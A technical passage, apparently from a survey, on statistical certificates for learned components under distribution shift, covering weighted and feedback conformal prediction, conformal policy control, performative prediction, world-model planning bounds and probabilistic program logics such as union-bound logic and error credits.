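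*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) treats the harder case in which the prediction must depend on the situation alone. One example is forecasting how patients will do under a new treatment policy from their records, before anyone has chosen a treatment. The records come from the same distribution as before, but the new policy changes the outcomes for a given record, so the weight must now depend on the outcome y. The weight is the probability of y for that record under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

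To compute this weight, they train a model to predict the outcome from the record and the action, then average its predicted probabilities over the actions each policy would choose. Because the threshold depends on the outcome, they run weighted conformal prediction separately for every candidate outcome on a grid. Even if both policies are known exactly, errors in the outcome model still affect the weights.

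All such weights assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives the example of a doctor who considers an existing condition that nobody entered in the data. If she gives a drug mainly to patients who are already very ill, the drug looks worse in the log than it is, and no amount of data corrects this.

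### Ratios estimated from samples

When the code does not determine w, a common approach is to train a second classifier to tell whether an input came from P or Q. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of inputs from each and gives an input probability g of coming from P, the estimated ratio is 1/g − 1. The inputs need no labels, so the team can collect them by running the program.

Errors in the weights weaken the guarantee directly. Taufiq and colleagues extend a result of Lei and Candès to show that weighted conformal prediction loses at most

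½ E_P|ŵ − w|

of its coverage, where ŵ is the estimated weight. If ŵ has mean 1, this quantity is the total variation distance between Q and the distribution that the estimated weights describe. With a mean error of 0.04, coverage could fall from 90% to 88%, which may be tolerable. But a component certified at 0.1% has little to spare, and a mean error of 0.002 could double its failure rate.

A limit on the *relative* error of the weights suits rare failures better. If the true ratio is never more than 1.3 times the estimated one, Q(B) is at most 1.3 times the value computed from the estimates, however small that value is. Park and colleagues limit the error in this way by sorting inputs into ten bins by the classifier's estimated ratio and counting how many held-out inputs from P and from Q fall into each bin. Clopper–Pearson limits on both shares then give an upper and a lower limit for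 w in that bin.

Suppose a bin holds 10% of 50,000 inputs from P and 20% of 50,000 inputs from Q. The simple estimate is w = 2. At the strict confidence level that Park and colleagues use, and with their allowance for variation inside the bin, the interval runs from about 1.8 to 2.3. The algorithm then computes the worst case by weighting each calibration example that the prediction set misses by its bin's upper limit, and each example that the set covers by the lower limit. The maximum ratio b is the highest upper limit of any bin. The probability that at least one interval is wrong adds to δ.

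Their experiments in 2021 used DomainNet, a collection of images in 345 classes and six styles, such as sketches and paintings. They trained a network on unlabelled images of one style and labelled images of all styles, calibrated it on 50,000 labelled images of all styles and tested it on that one style. They did the same with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 20,000 calibration images and 13 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur. The label sets were allowed to miss the true label on at most 10% of images, with 99.999% confidence. The table gives the average miss rate over 100 random trials, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

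| New images | No correction | Weighted conformal | ε divided by b | Rejection sampling with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 14.2% (13) | 11.6% (19) | 2.0% (142) | 7.8% (40) |
| Paintings | 15.9% (15) | 11.3% (30) | 2.5% (125) | 7.6% (53) |
| Quick drawings | 6.9% (6) | 9.7% (4) | 2.1% (24) | 6.7% (6) |
| Infographics | 36.3% (36) | 11.4% (165) | 0% (345) | 7.8% (216) |
| Damaged photographs | 12.7% (9) | 11.1% (67) | 0% (1,000) | 6.1% (36) |

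Dividing the permitted miss rate by the maximum ratio was safe but produced very large sets, which contained every label for infographics and damaged photographs. Weighted conformal prediction exceeded the permitted miss rate in four of the five rows, but its theorem assumes exact weights and these were estimated. The version with intervals never exceeded the permitted rate, though its sets were still large where the network was inaccurate. For example, the network misclassified 71% of infographics.

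The theory behind the intervals assumes that the densities of P and Q hardly vary within a bin. Guaranteeing this would require the number of bins to grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Park and colleagues therefore choose the bins by a heuristic, and they say that there is no systematic way to set the allowance for variation. So the 99.999% confidence depends on an assumption that nobody has checked for real images.

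Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, prove that some assumption about the density ratio between the two input distributions is unavoidable. Suppose a method used a finite sample and no other knowledge of the ratio, and guaranteed a miss rate of at most 10% with 99% confidence for every possible covariate shift. Its prediction sets would then have to include almost any given answer at least 89% of the time, even if that answer was implausible.

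Their own method's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. The method combines an estimate of the ratio with an estimate of how likely the set is to miss the answer for each input, and the product of the two errors determines how far the confidence may fall short of 1 − δ. If both errors shrink like n^(−1/2), the shortfall shrinks like n^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. They used the method on data about HIV risk in South Africa to carry predictions from urban and rural communities to those on the edges of cities. It removes the need to choose bins, but a guarantee that holds only in the limit cannot give a team a certificate from 4,603 tests.

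Other successors keep a finite-sample guarantee but require other assumptions. Park and colleagues mention a method by Jin, Ren and Candès that assumes known upper and lower limits on the weights and uses the most conservative threshold those limits allow. This works well when the program's code supplies the limits, for instance when a filter's pass rate lies between 1% and 2% depending on the weather.

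### Long runs

The weight for a whole run is the product of the ratios for each random choice the agent makes. Suppose the old policy brakes with probability 50% at every step and the new one with probability 66%. The weight for a single step then has a second moment of 1.1, which reduces the effective sample size by only about a tenth. Over 100 independent steps, the second moment grows to 1.1^100, or about 13,800, so 4,603 recorded runs have an effective sample size of one third of a run.

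The collapse comes later by Chatterjee and Diaconis's criterion. The KL divergence K grows by 0.051 per step, so e^K is about 160 after 100 steps. Since ln w varies by about 3 around its mean, a safe number of runs is then perhaps several thousand. This number also grows exponentially with the number of steps, and e^K alone is about 26,000 after 200 steps.

The same multiplication can occur across the features of a single input. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) reports earlier arguments that small effective sample sizes are more common when inputs have many dimensions. A slight change in each of 100 independent features reduces the effective sample size as much as the same change in each of 100 successive decisions.

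Most of this variation may be irrelevant to the component. Whether a car braked 90 steps ago hardly affects the current image. The usual remedy is to weight each recorded step by a state-occupancy ratio:

w_t(s) = (probability that the new policy is in state s at step t) / (probability that the old policy was).

Here the state s describes the car and its surroundings at that moment. This ratio is the average of the whole-run ratios over all the old policy's histories that lead to s, and averaging cannot increase the second moment. In the braking example, suppose only the previous action affects the current image. The occupancy ratio is then 1.32 after braking and 0.68 otherwise, and its second moment is 1.1 at both step 2 and step 100. Taufiq traces the approach to work by Liu, Xie, Kallus and their co-authors on what they call the curse of horizon.

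The remedy requires a state detailed enough that, given the state, the component's failure probability and the environment's response to each action are the same under both policies. If another driver remembers being cut off a minute ago and the state omits it, two situations with the same recorded state may lead to different images. Adding the missing history to the state fixes this but reintroduces some of the multiplied ratios. The old runs must also have visited every state that the new policy can reach.

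The occupancy ratio depends on how the environment responds, so it usually isn't known exactly even when both policies are. The team has to estimate it from a simulator or from recorded state transitions. If the estimate has a mean absolute error of 0.02, the computed failure rate can be too low by one percentage point, ten times the certified 0.1%. The result is a failure rate per call, so bounding the failure rate of a whole run again requires the union bound, which also adds up the errors of all 100 estimates.

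## What happens when the agent's own actions choose the inputs?

The weights in the previous section apply to a policy that someone fixed before looking at the calibration data. But engineers often use a certificate to decide how the agent may act. The certificate then affects the policy and, through it, the inputs that determine whether the certificate holds.

Suppose a car may drive at 50 km/h if its obstacle detector has a certified failure rate of at most 0.1%, and must otherwise drive at 30 km/h. The engineers test at 30 km/h and get a bound of 0.1%, so the car speeds up. At 50 km/h, motion blur raises the failure rate to 0.3%. New tests reveal this and the car slows down, but tests at 30 km/h then permit 50 km/h again. The certificate is correct for 30 km/h, but the rule uses it to justify driving at 50 km/h. The engineers can test both speeds here, but they couldn't test every policy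 if there were thousands.

The new policy changes the inputs, and the team has already used the calibration data to choose that policy. Weights can correct for the change in inputs, but reusing the data requires a separate correction.

### Choosing a policy with the calibration data

Reusing data would be a problem even if the agent's actions had no effect on its inputs. Suppose a team tests 100 versions of a classifier on the same 4,603 images and keeps one that makes no errors. Each version has at most a 1% chance of receiving a false certificate. If the versions' results were independent, the chance that at least one receives a false certificate could be up to 63%. Because the team picks from the versions that passed, it could pick a falsely certified one.

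If the team fixes the list of versions in advance, the union bound covers all of them with a small increase in ε. Certifying each of 100 versions with δ = 0.01/100 raises ε from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a million versions would raise it only to 0.4%. The increase is larger if the team designs each version after seeing how the previous one did. After 100 rounds in which the team learns only "pass" or "fail", it could have reached any of about 2^100 versions, and covering them all raises ε to 1.6%. If the team sees the exact error rate each time, it could have reached far more versions.

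In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the danger of reusing held-out data. They generated data with 10,000 features and random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They then selected 500 features whose correlation with the labels had the same sign in the training and held-out data. The resulting classifier appeared to be 63% accurate on the held-out data.

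One remedy is a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. When the analyst asks for the accuracy of a new classifier, the program computes it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two results are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and counts this toward a fixed limit on such answers. The program also adds noise to the comparison. This noise makes the procedure differentially private, so no single held-out example can have much influence on the analyst's next question. The answers therefore stay accurate even when each question depends on earlier answers. With methods of this kind, the sample size needed for k such questions grows roughly with √k, whereas using fresh data for every question would make it grow in proportion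 to k.

Adding noise works better for error rates of several percent than for a component certified at 0.1%. With 4,603 held-out examples, one example changes the failure rate by 0.02 percentage points. To keep any one example from changing the probability of an answer by more than about 10%, the program needs noise with a typical size of 0.2 percentage points, which is twice the certified failure rate.

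A fresh test set for the final policy also solves the reuse problem. But if the team collects it while the old policy is running, the inputs will still result from the old policy's actions rather than the final policy's.

### Feedback covariate shift

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, study a protein engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then searches for a new one that the model rates highly. They call the resulting change in inputs feedback covariate shift and define it in three steps:

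1. Nature supplies n training examples, drawn independently from P.
2. These examples determine a new input distribution, for instance through a model trained on them.
3. A new input comes from this distribution, and its correct answer depends on the input in the same way as before.

A protein meets the last condition because its brightness does not depend on why someone made it. Fannjiang and colleagues also mention self-driving cars that use computer vision. The condition can fail for these cars. In the earlier example with two tail lamps, a change in following distance changed the correct answer for the same image.

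Weighted conformal prediction asks how likely each of the n + 1 examples is to be the new one. With feedback, this question is more complicated. If example i had been the new input, it would not have been in the training data, and the actual new example would have been there in its place. The engineer would have trained a slightly different model and searched in a slightly different region. The weight of example i is therefore proportional to

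(probability of choosing x_i after training on all the other examples) / P(x_i),

where "all the other examples" includes the new one. Since the new example's correct answer is unknown, the method tries every candidate answer on a grid, computes the weights and scores for each, and keeps the candidates whose score is not unusually high. The resulting set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − ε, averaged over the training data and the new input.

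In general, the method has to train n + 1 models for each candidate answer, where n is the number of training examples. With 96 training examples and the grid of 111 candidate answers that Fannjiang and colleagues used, a single prediction set requires 10,767 models. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression, needs only 97 because each prediction is a linear function of the candidate answer.

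An engineer with plenty of data can avoid the problem by training the model on one part and keeping the rest for calibration. The distribution of new inputs then does not depend on the calibration data, so ordinary weighted conformal prediction applies. This works only if nobody uses the calibration data to adjust the search.

They tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein whose brightness other researchers had already measured. In each of 2,000 trials, they trained on 96 to 384 variants and drew a new one with probability proportional to e^(λ · predicted brightness). The target was 90% coverage, and for blue fluorescence the actual coverage never exceeded 92.4%, so the intervals were little wider than necessary. The intervals widened as λ increased and the search favored predicted brightness more strongly. With 96 training variants and λ of 4 or more, many intervals covered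 the entire range of brightness.

A second experiment used more than eight million measured variants of a virus shell, enough to split into training and calibration sets. Coverage stayed close to 90%, but at the most aggressive setting more than 17% of the designed variants received an infinitely wide prediction set. An engineer could treat such a set as a warning that the search has moved too far from the data.

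### Several rounds of feedback

An agent that learns as it goes chooses each input after seeing the results of all its earlier choices. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extends the method to this case. For each order in which the observed examples could have arrived, the extended method multiplies the probabilities with which the agent would have chosen each input, given the ones before it. The weight of example i is the sum of these products over the orders that end with example i, divided by the sum over all orders.

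For an arbitrary distribution of n + 1 examples, this takes (n + 1)! evaluations. It takes fewer if the first n examples were independent draws and the agent chose only the last few. With 32 initial examples and five choices by the agent, there are 33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37 terms, or about 52 million. With ten choices, there are about 5 × 10^15.

The paper reduces the computation with an estimate that uses only the agent's last d choices, but this estimate lacks the exact guarantee. With d = 2, the fifth step needs 36 × 37 = 1,332 terms. In protein-design experiments with 32 initial examples, the estimate kept coverage above the target at all five steps, while methods that ignored the feedback or assumed a single round did not maintain coverage. With a neural network and d = 3 or 4, coverage held for ten steps, although some intervals were infinitely wide. In active learning, where the agent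 requests labels for the inputs with the most uncertain predictions, a version with d = 3 maintained coverage for 70 steps.

These methods describe the uncertainty of a policy that someone has already chosen. If a team computes prediction sets for many policies and picks the one with the smallest sets, the choice depends on the calibration data, and the weights don't account for that dependence.

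### Conformal policy control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice of policy part of the calibration. They start with a safe policy whose risk is already below the user's tolerance α. Risk here means the average loss, for example the share of actions that break a rule. A second policy performs better but may be unsafe, and the method finds a compromise between the two:

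1. Run the safe policy and record each situation, the action and the loss. Use some of the records to train the new policy and keep the rest for calibration.
2. Choose a cap β. In each situation, give every action the smaller of its probability under the new policy and β times its probability under the safe policy. Then rescale these values so that they add up to 1.
3. Use importance weights to estimate the capped policy's risk from the calibration records. Add one imaginary record with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss.
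4. Start with a very small cap, which reproduces the safe policy, and raise it until the estimate exceeds α. Keep the last cap before that.
5. To act, draw an action from the new policy. If its ratio to the safe policy is above the cap, accept it only with probability β divided by that ratio. Otherwise accept it. After a rejection, draw again.

Suppose a car at a junction can wait, go slowly or go fast, and the tolerance is 5%.

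| Action | Safe policy | New policy | Ratio | Chance of breaking a rule | Policy with a cap of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0% | 22.5% |
| Go slowly | 9% | 30% | 3.3 | 3% | 67.4% |
| Go fast | 1% | 60% | 60 | 20% | 10.1% |

The safe policy breaks a rule in 0.5% of cases and the new one in 12.9%. If the team knew all these numbers, it could raise the cap to 7.3. With 1,000 calibration records that match the averages, the imaginary record limits the cap to about 4.5, and the capped policy's true risk is 4.0%. With 10,000 records, the cap would be about 6.9. At a cap of 4.5, the car accepts "go fast" in 7.5% of the cases in which the new policy suggests it, and it needs 2.2 draws per action on average. Rescaling brings the final ratio for "go fast" to about 10, so the deployed policy's maximum ratio is higher than β. An action that the safe policy never takes stays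 forbidden under every cap.

The search runs from small caps to large ones because the risk need not rise steadily with the cap. A large cap might pass by luck after smaller ones have failed. The remaining influence of the data on the choice appears in the guarantee. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and α is below one half, the expected loss is at most

α + (1 − α) · s,

where s limits the average relative change in the cap when one calibration record is replaced by another. With α = 5% and s = 1%, the bound is 5.95%. With α = 0.1%, an s of just 0.1% would double the bound. Stability here does the work of the noise in Dwork and colleagues' method, since in both cases no single record may influence the choice much. The junction example would do badly on this measure. Among 1,000 records from the safe policy, only about ten involve going fast, and about two of those break a rule. One more such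 violation would raise the estimate by about a percentage point and lower the cap considerably.

The theorem requires exact weights, which involve the same sums over orderings as before. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. They ran three experiments:

- In medical question answering, a threshold removed doubtful claims from the answers of a language model, and the permitted share of false claims among the rest varied. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share stayed at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as its competitors. This tested only a related method for setting thresholds, since no policy changed.
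- In active learning on three datasets, the agent could break an artificial rule in at most 20% of its choices. It kept to this limit while its prediction error fell, and in some cases its error was lower than without the limit.
- In a synthetic version of molecular design, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols. Without control, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. The method kept it near the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the agent wasted fewer trials.

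A tolerance of 20% or 60% is far above the failure rates that a safety certificate needs, so these experiments provide little evidence about rare failures.

The method also assumes a stationary environment, in which situations keep arriving as before. Old and new data then differ only in how the policies distribute their actions, which the agent knows. Patients' questions may come close to meeting this assumption, but in driving, each action affects the next situation, and other people adapt to the car. Prinster and colleagues note that if the situations shift, the team may have to recalibrate or accept a gap in the guarantee.

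### From average risk to high confidence

Conformal policy control limits risk only on average over calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can lead to a policy whose risk is well above α. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) instead limit the probability of choosing such a policy to δ. They estimate how far each candidate policy's computed risk might be below its true risk, take a high quantile of the largest such error over all candidates, and add it to every candidate's computed risk. Because this margin covers all candidates at once, the agent can use any candidate whose corrected risk is at most α. If there are none, it uses the safe policy.

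They also replace the sum over orderings with a faster approximation. It starts from a table with a row for each policy and a column for each recorded example, where each entry is the probability that the policy would have chosen the recorded action. The algorithm alternately rescales the rows and columns until each one adds up to 1, and the last row gives the weights. For 1,000 examples, it works with about a million entries instead of 1,000 factorial orderings.

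In simulated breast cancer diagnosis, the limit on missed cancers was 4%, and the agent was allowed to exceed it with probability 10%. The method met this requirement over 500 runs, as it did in a stock-picking task. Two further tests used language models but had no feedback, because the sequence of models was fixed in advance or no policy changed. The theorem covers only a finite list of policies that give every action at least some minimum probability. It holds only as the number of rounds goes to infinity, so it can't provide a certificate from a given number of tests.

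### When people react to the agent

When a prediction affects the outcome, repeated retraining may or may not converge. Suppose a navigation app forecasts a travel time of θ minutes on a busy road. Longer forecasts lead more drivers to avoid the road, so the trip takes 30 − θ/2 minutes. A first forecast of 30 minutes leads to a trip of 15. The app then forecasts 15, the trip takes 22.5, and the following forecasts approach 20 minutes, where forecast and trip agree. If drivers reacted more strongly, so that the trip took 44 − 1.2θ minutes, forecast and trip would still agree at 20, but the forecasts would swing more and more widely around it.

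Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyse such loops in *Performative Prediction*. They assume that a change in the model's parameters moves the data distribution by at most s times as much, measured by the Wasserstein distance. Repeated retraining then converges if s · b/g is below 1, where b is the smoothness of the loss and g is its strong convexity. Together, b and g limit how far the best model moves when the data move. In the road example with squared error, b equals g, so the condition is s < 1. Retraining converges to a stable model, meaning the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might do better on the data that it would produce. The theorem also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts before convergence, such as in the round where the model predicts 15 minutes for a trip that takes 22.5.

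A car needs to be safe in every round. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues achieve this by adding a margin for the reaction that the next change of policy might cause. In each episode, the car drives many times with its current plan, and conformal prediction gives the radius q that would have been large enough for the pedestrians' actual paths. The new radius r′ must then satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ |r′ − r|,

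where r is the current radius. The gain κ is the product of two Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on how fast one quantity changes with another. One limits how much the plan changes with the radius, and the other how much pedestrians' paths change with the plan. If q is below r, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

Suppose the car starts with r = 2 metres, the recordings give q = 0.8 metres, and κ is 0.2. The new radius is then 1 metre, because reducing the radius by 1 metre can move the pedestrians' paths by at most 0.2 metres, and 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. A radius of 0.8 metres would leave no room for the pedestrians' reaction to the change. If q is greater than r, the radius has to grow to (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which requires κ < 1.

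The radius converges if κ is below 1/3. When the radius has to grow, the rule overshoots to allow for the reaction, so an error in one episode can be multiplied by up to 2κ/(1 − κ) in the next. This factor is 1/2 at κ = 0.2 and 1 at κ = 1/3. Sampling errors in q also leave a permanent error of up to 1/(1 − 3κ) times their size.

In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the team used 1,000 runs per episode and a coverage target of 90%. The radius shrank to about 0.78, and coverage stayed at or above the target. When the car recalibrated but left out the margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius had settled. A radius of about 0.54 from a single calibration gave almost no coverage.

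In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others. Its radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre within five episodes, and its reward rose from 1.6 to 2.68. However, the convergence theorem did not apply because the gain was 0.6. All the methods, including those without a margin, avoided every collision, but this was a weak test of safety because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

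Each episode's guarantee had 95% confidence, so over 20 episodes the union bound gives no joint confidence. The method's allowance for sampling error is also too coarse for rare failures. For a permitted failure rate of 0.1%, it would need about 1.5 million runs per episode, whereas about 3,000 would be enough with the exact binomial formula and the largest recorded deviation as the radius. The Lipschitz constant for pedestrians is harder to justify. A pedestrian who crosses only if the car seems to be slowing down may switch between two very different paths after a tiny change in the car's speed, so no constant of moderate size describes their behavior.

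A weaker guarantee needs no limit on how fast people's behaviour changes. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, adjust the size of the prediction sets while the robot is running. After every miss the threshold goes up, and after every success it goes down a little. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and η sets the step size, the share of misses over any W consecutive steps is at most

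α + (1 + η)/(ηW).

For α = 10% and η = 0.1, the bound is 21% over 100 steps and 10.1% over 10,000. The car switches to a cautious policy when the threshold indicates high uncertainty. Huang and colleagues extend the guarantee to such policies by assuming that misses become rare if the cautious policy runs for long enough, for example because slow driving makes prediction easier.

The policies were trained on a simulated highway at 20 to 30 metres per second and then allowed speeds of up to 50. Runs ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. The fast policy lasted 13.3 seconds on average and the switching policy 34.9 seconds, at a lower speed. The guarantee concerns the long-run share of wrong predictions, so the wrong predictions could all occur in the few seconds before a crash.

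### Planning with a learned world model

Some agents plan with a learned world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The planner simulates many plans and chooses the one with the best predicted result. As with the highest-scoring grasp in the third section, this favours plans whose predicted results are too good. Suppose 100 routes take equally long, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of one minute. The route with the shortest estimate will on average seem 2.5 minutes faster than it is. Smith and Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse. Prinster and colleagues, who cite them, point out that it gets worse when optimisation moves the agent away from its data.

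A model can be right almost all the time on recorded drives and still be useless for planning. Suppose no recording shows a collision, and the model therefore predicts that a car can drive straight through a parked lorry. This error affects only 0.1% of the recorded situations, those where the driver swerved around a lorry. But a planner that looks for the fastest route will choose to drive straight through the lorry whenever it can.

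A result called the simulation lemma relates the model's errors to the outcome of a plan. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved an early version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for models that are accurate in every state. A later form needs only an average. Let d(s, a) be the total variation distance between the model's predicted distribution of next states and the true one, after action a in state s. Start with a real run of T steps and replace one step at a time with the model's prediction, beginning with the last. Each replacement changes the probability of a crash by at most the average of d at that step. All earlier steps are still real, so the average is over states that the policy reaches in the real world. Adding up the replacements gives

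|Pr(crash in the model) − Pr(crash in reality)| ≤ E[d(s_1, a_1) + ... + d(s_T, a_T)].

If the average error is 0.1% at each of 100 steps, the simulated crash probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. If the payoff is up to 1 per step, the simulated total payoff is within about 5 of the true total, out of a possible 100, by the same kind of sum as for the loss from a failure.

The lemma needs the model's error on the states and actions of the policy that the agent will use, but tests on recorded data measure it on those of the old policy. Researchers in reinforcement learning connect the two with the concentrability coefficient C, which is the maximum ratio M from the second section, applied to combinations of state and action at any step. If the model's average error on the data is ε, then the crash probabilities differ by at most

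C T ε.

With C = 20 and T = 100, keeping this difference below one percentage point requires an ε of 0.0005%. If the world is deterministic, d is 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right, so testers can count errors as usual. They would need about 920,000 tests without a failure. In a random world, testers can't tell from a single outcome whether the predicted probabilities were correct, so measuring d is much harder.

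C can also be enormous. Suppose an agent reaches a certain state only by making 20 particular left-or-right choices in a row, and the recorded agent chose at random. The state appears at that point in about one recorded run in a million, but a planner that scores it highest will go there every time. C is then at least a million. A bound for the planner's final policy must also cover every policy the planner might have chosen, because the choice depends on the model's errors.

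One remedy is to limit how far the plan may depart from the data, as conformal policy control does with its cap. Many other methods penalise plans that differ from recorded behaviour or enter poorly known states. Prinster and colleagues observe that the size of such a penalty doesn't correspond to any particular failure rate, so engineers usually set it by trial and error. If the penalty is at least as large as the model's true error, a plan can't be worse than its penalised score. But the error is hardest to estimate where data are scarce, which is where the penalty matters most.

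The team can also retrain the model on real runs of the new plan, much as DAgger does for imitation learning. This corrects the errors that the planner has found, but the planner may then find others. The real runs also include the failures that the model didn't predict.

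## How can a program logic use a certificate that holds only on average?

So far we have worked out each bound by hand, one program at a time. A program logic is a set of rules for deriving such bounds from a program's text, in steps small enough for a computer to check.

Most program logics descend from Hoare logic, whose statements are triples of the form {Φ} c {Ψ}. A triple means that if condition Φ holds before command c runs, condition Ψ holds when c finishes. For example, {x ≥ 0} y = x + 1 {y ≥ 1} is valid. When the condition after one command is also the condition before the next, the two triples combine into one for the whole sequence. The person writing the proof can therefore treat each part of a program separately.

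### Adding up failure probabilities

Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, attach a number β, the index, to each triple. A triple with index β is valid if, from every starting state that satisfies Φ, the command violates Ψ with probability at most β. The main rules are:

- In a sequence of commands, the indices add up. This is the union bound.
- An if-statement has the larger of its two branches' indices.
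- A loop that runs at most k times has k times the index of its body.
- A random draw can have any postcondition, with an index at least as large as the probability that the condition fails. The prover supplies this fact as an axiom for each distribution.

One example is a program that adds random noise to the score of each of several candidates, to protect the privacy of the data, and then picks the candidate with the best noisy score. With 100 candidates and a privacy parameter of 1, the noise on any one score exceeds 18.4 with probability at most 0.01%. The loop rule adds these probabilities over the 100 candidates, so the probability that any of the noise values exceeds 18.4 is at most 1%. If none does, the chosen candidate's true score is within 36.8 of the best.

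The same paper translates these proofs into ordinary Hoare logic. The translation adds a program variable that starts at zero and grows by the permitted failure probability at each random draw. The prover shows that this variable never exceeds β.

### Why the call alone has no useful triple

Suppose we want a triple for the command `label = classify(x)` with the postcondition that the label is correct. The index must hold for every starting state, including those in which x belongs to B, the set of inputs on which the classifier fails. A deterministic classifier is certain to be wrong in those states, so unless B is empty, the only valid index is 1, rather than the certified ε.

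The certificate supplies an axiom for the draw. Since P(B) is at most ε, the command "draw x from P" has the postcondition "x is not in B" with index ε. When x is not in B, the call gives a correct label with index 0, so the two commands together have index ε. The prover doesn't need to know which inputs B contains. She also doesn't need a rule for δ, because the certificate is an assumption of the proof and the conclusion holds with the same confidence, 1 − δ.

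This is enough for the branch in the third section, which reads one frame and may skip the call. Its index is 0.1% per run. The retry loop is harder. *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018) points out that the union bound logic needs a fixed limit on the number of iterations, and a loop that waits for a dark frame has no such limit. If the loop is limited to ten tries, the logic gives an index of 1%. Code that changes x between the draw and the call is also a problem, because the certificate provides no axiom for the changed input. If the program brightens the image, for example, "x is not in B" still describes the original image.

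Self-correction, also from the third section, avoids the obstacle because the program makes its own random draw. The method's error bound of 2ε holds for every x, so the triple for the whole calculation has index 2ε in every starting state.

A triple of this kind remains useful even when unknown code makes the calls. *Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* (Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues, 2021) proves a rule for code that calls a procedure at most k times and cannot access the procedure's private memory. If each call breaks a given condition with probability at most β, the whole run breaks it with probability at most kβ. With ε = 0.1% and ten calls, the self-corrected function gives a wrong answer in at most 2% of runs, even if the unknown code chooses each x after seeing the earlier results. The obstacle classifier has no such bound, because the code might choose an image from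 B every time.

### Conditions that describe distributions

One way round the obstacle is to let conditions describe a distribution over program states instead of a single state. Ellora, the logic in *An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs* (2018), works like this. The certificate then becomes a triple for the call alone:

{x follows P} label = classify(x) {Pr(label is wrong) ≤ ε}.

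The paper also shows that Ellora can express every triple provable in the union bound logic. The precondition becomes "Φ holds with certainty", and the postcondition becomes "Ψ fails with probability at most β".

Here is the filter-and-classify program again, written as a loop:

```
x = camera.read()
while not is_dark(x): x = camera.read()
label = classify(x)
```

Let p be the share of dark images under P, here 1%, and assume that every call to `camera.read()` makes an independent draw from P. A proof with conditions about distributions runs as follows:

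1. After the first line, x follows P.
2. At the start of every iteration, the dark images among the possible values of x occur in the same proportions as under P. This is true after step 1. An iteration keeps dark images and replaces all others with fresh draws from P, so it stays true.
3. The loop ends with probability 1. Then x is dark, so it follows P restricted to dark images.
4. This restriction makes any set of images at most 1/p times as likely as under P. Hence Pr(x is in B) ≤ ε/p.
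5. After the call, Pr(label is wrong) ≤ ε/p, which is 10% for ε = 0.1%.

Step 2 requires independence, so it is false in the third section's tunnel example, where the next frame depends on the current one.

Some later logics can also express independence. Separation logic, developed for reasoning about memory, has a connective that joins claims about separate parts of memory. Probabilistic versions use it to join claims about independent random variables. Suppose a program calls the classifier only when the battery is nearly full, and the battery level is independent of the frame. Then x still follows P inside the branch, and at most a share ε of the calls fail. This reasoning does not apply to the radar check in the first section, because an echo depends on what is in front of the camera. *First Steps Towards Probabilistic Iris* (2026) describes work towards a logic that handles both independence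 and conditioning in programs that allocate memory as they run.

Conditions about distributions complicate a logic's foundations. Li, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) write in *Elton* that no logic of this kind has good support for unknown code in languages where functions can receive other functions and share memory. Their example is a program that stores a fair coin flip and gives unknown code two operations, one that flips the coin again and one that turns it over. The coin stays fair however often the code uses them, because the code can't read the result. Code that could read it would be able to turn over every tail and leave only heads.

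Similarly, suppose P is a symmetric distribution over camera frames, so that mirroring a frame doesn't change how likely it is. If unknown code can only request a new frame or mirror the current one, without seeing it, x still follows P. But code that sees the frames can keep requesting new ones until it gets a dark one, and then x may no longer follow P.

### Error credits

The other way round keeps ordinary conditions about single states and treats the permitted failure probability as a budget. Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues (2024), in *Error Credits*, call their logic Eris. Its conditions may include credit(ε), which means that the prover still has a failure probability of ε to spend. Three rules govern credits:

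- credit(a + b) can be split into credit(a) and credit(b), and the two can be joined again.
- credit(1) proves anything, because no failure probability exceeds 1.
- Before a random draw, a prover with credit(ε) may choose any non-negative function F whose average over the possible results is ε. After the draw gives x, she has credit(F(x)).

If she can prove {credit(ε)} c {Ψ}, then c ends in violation of Ψ with probability at most ε.

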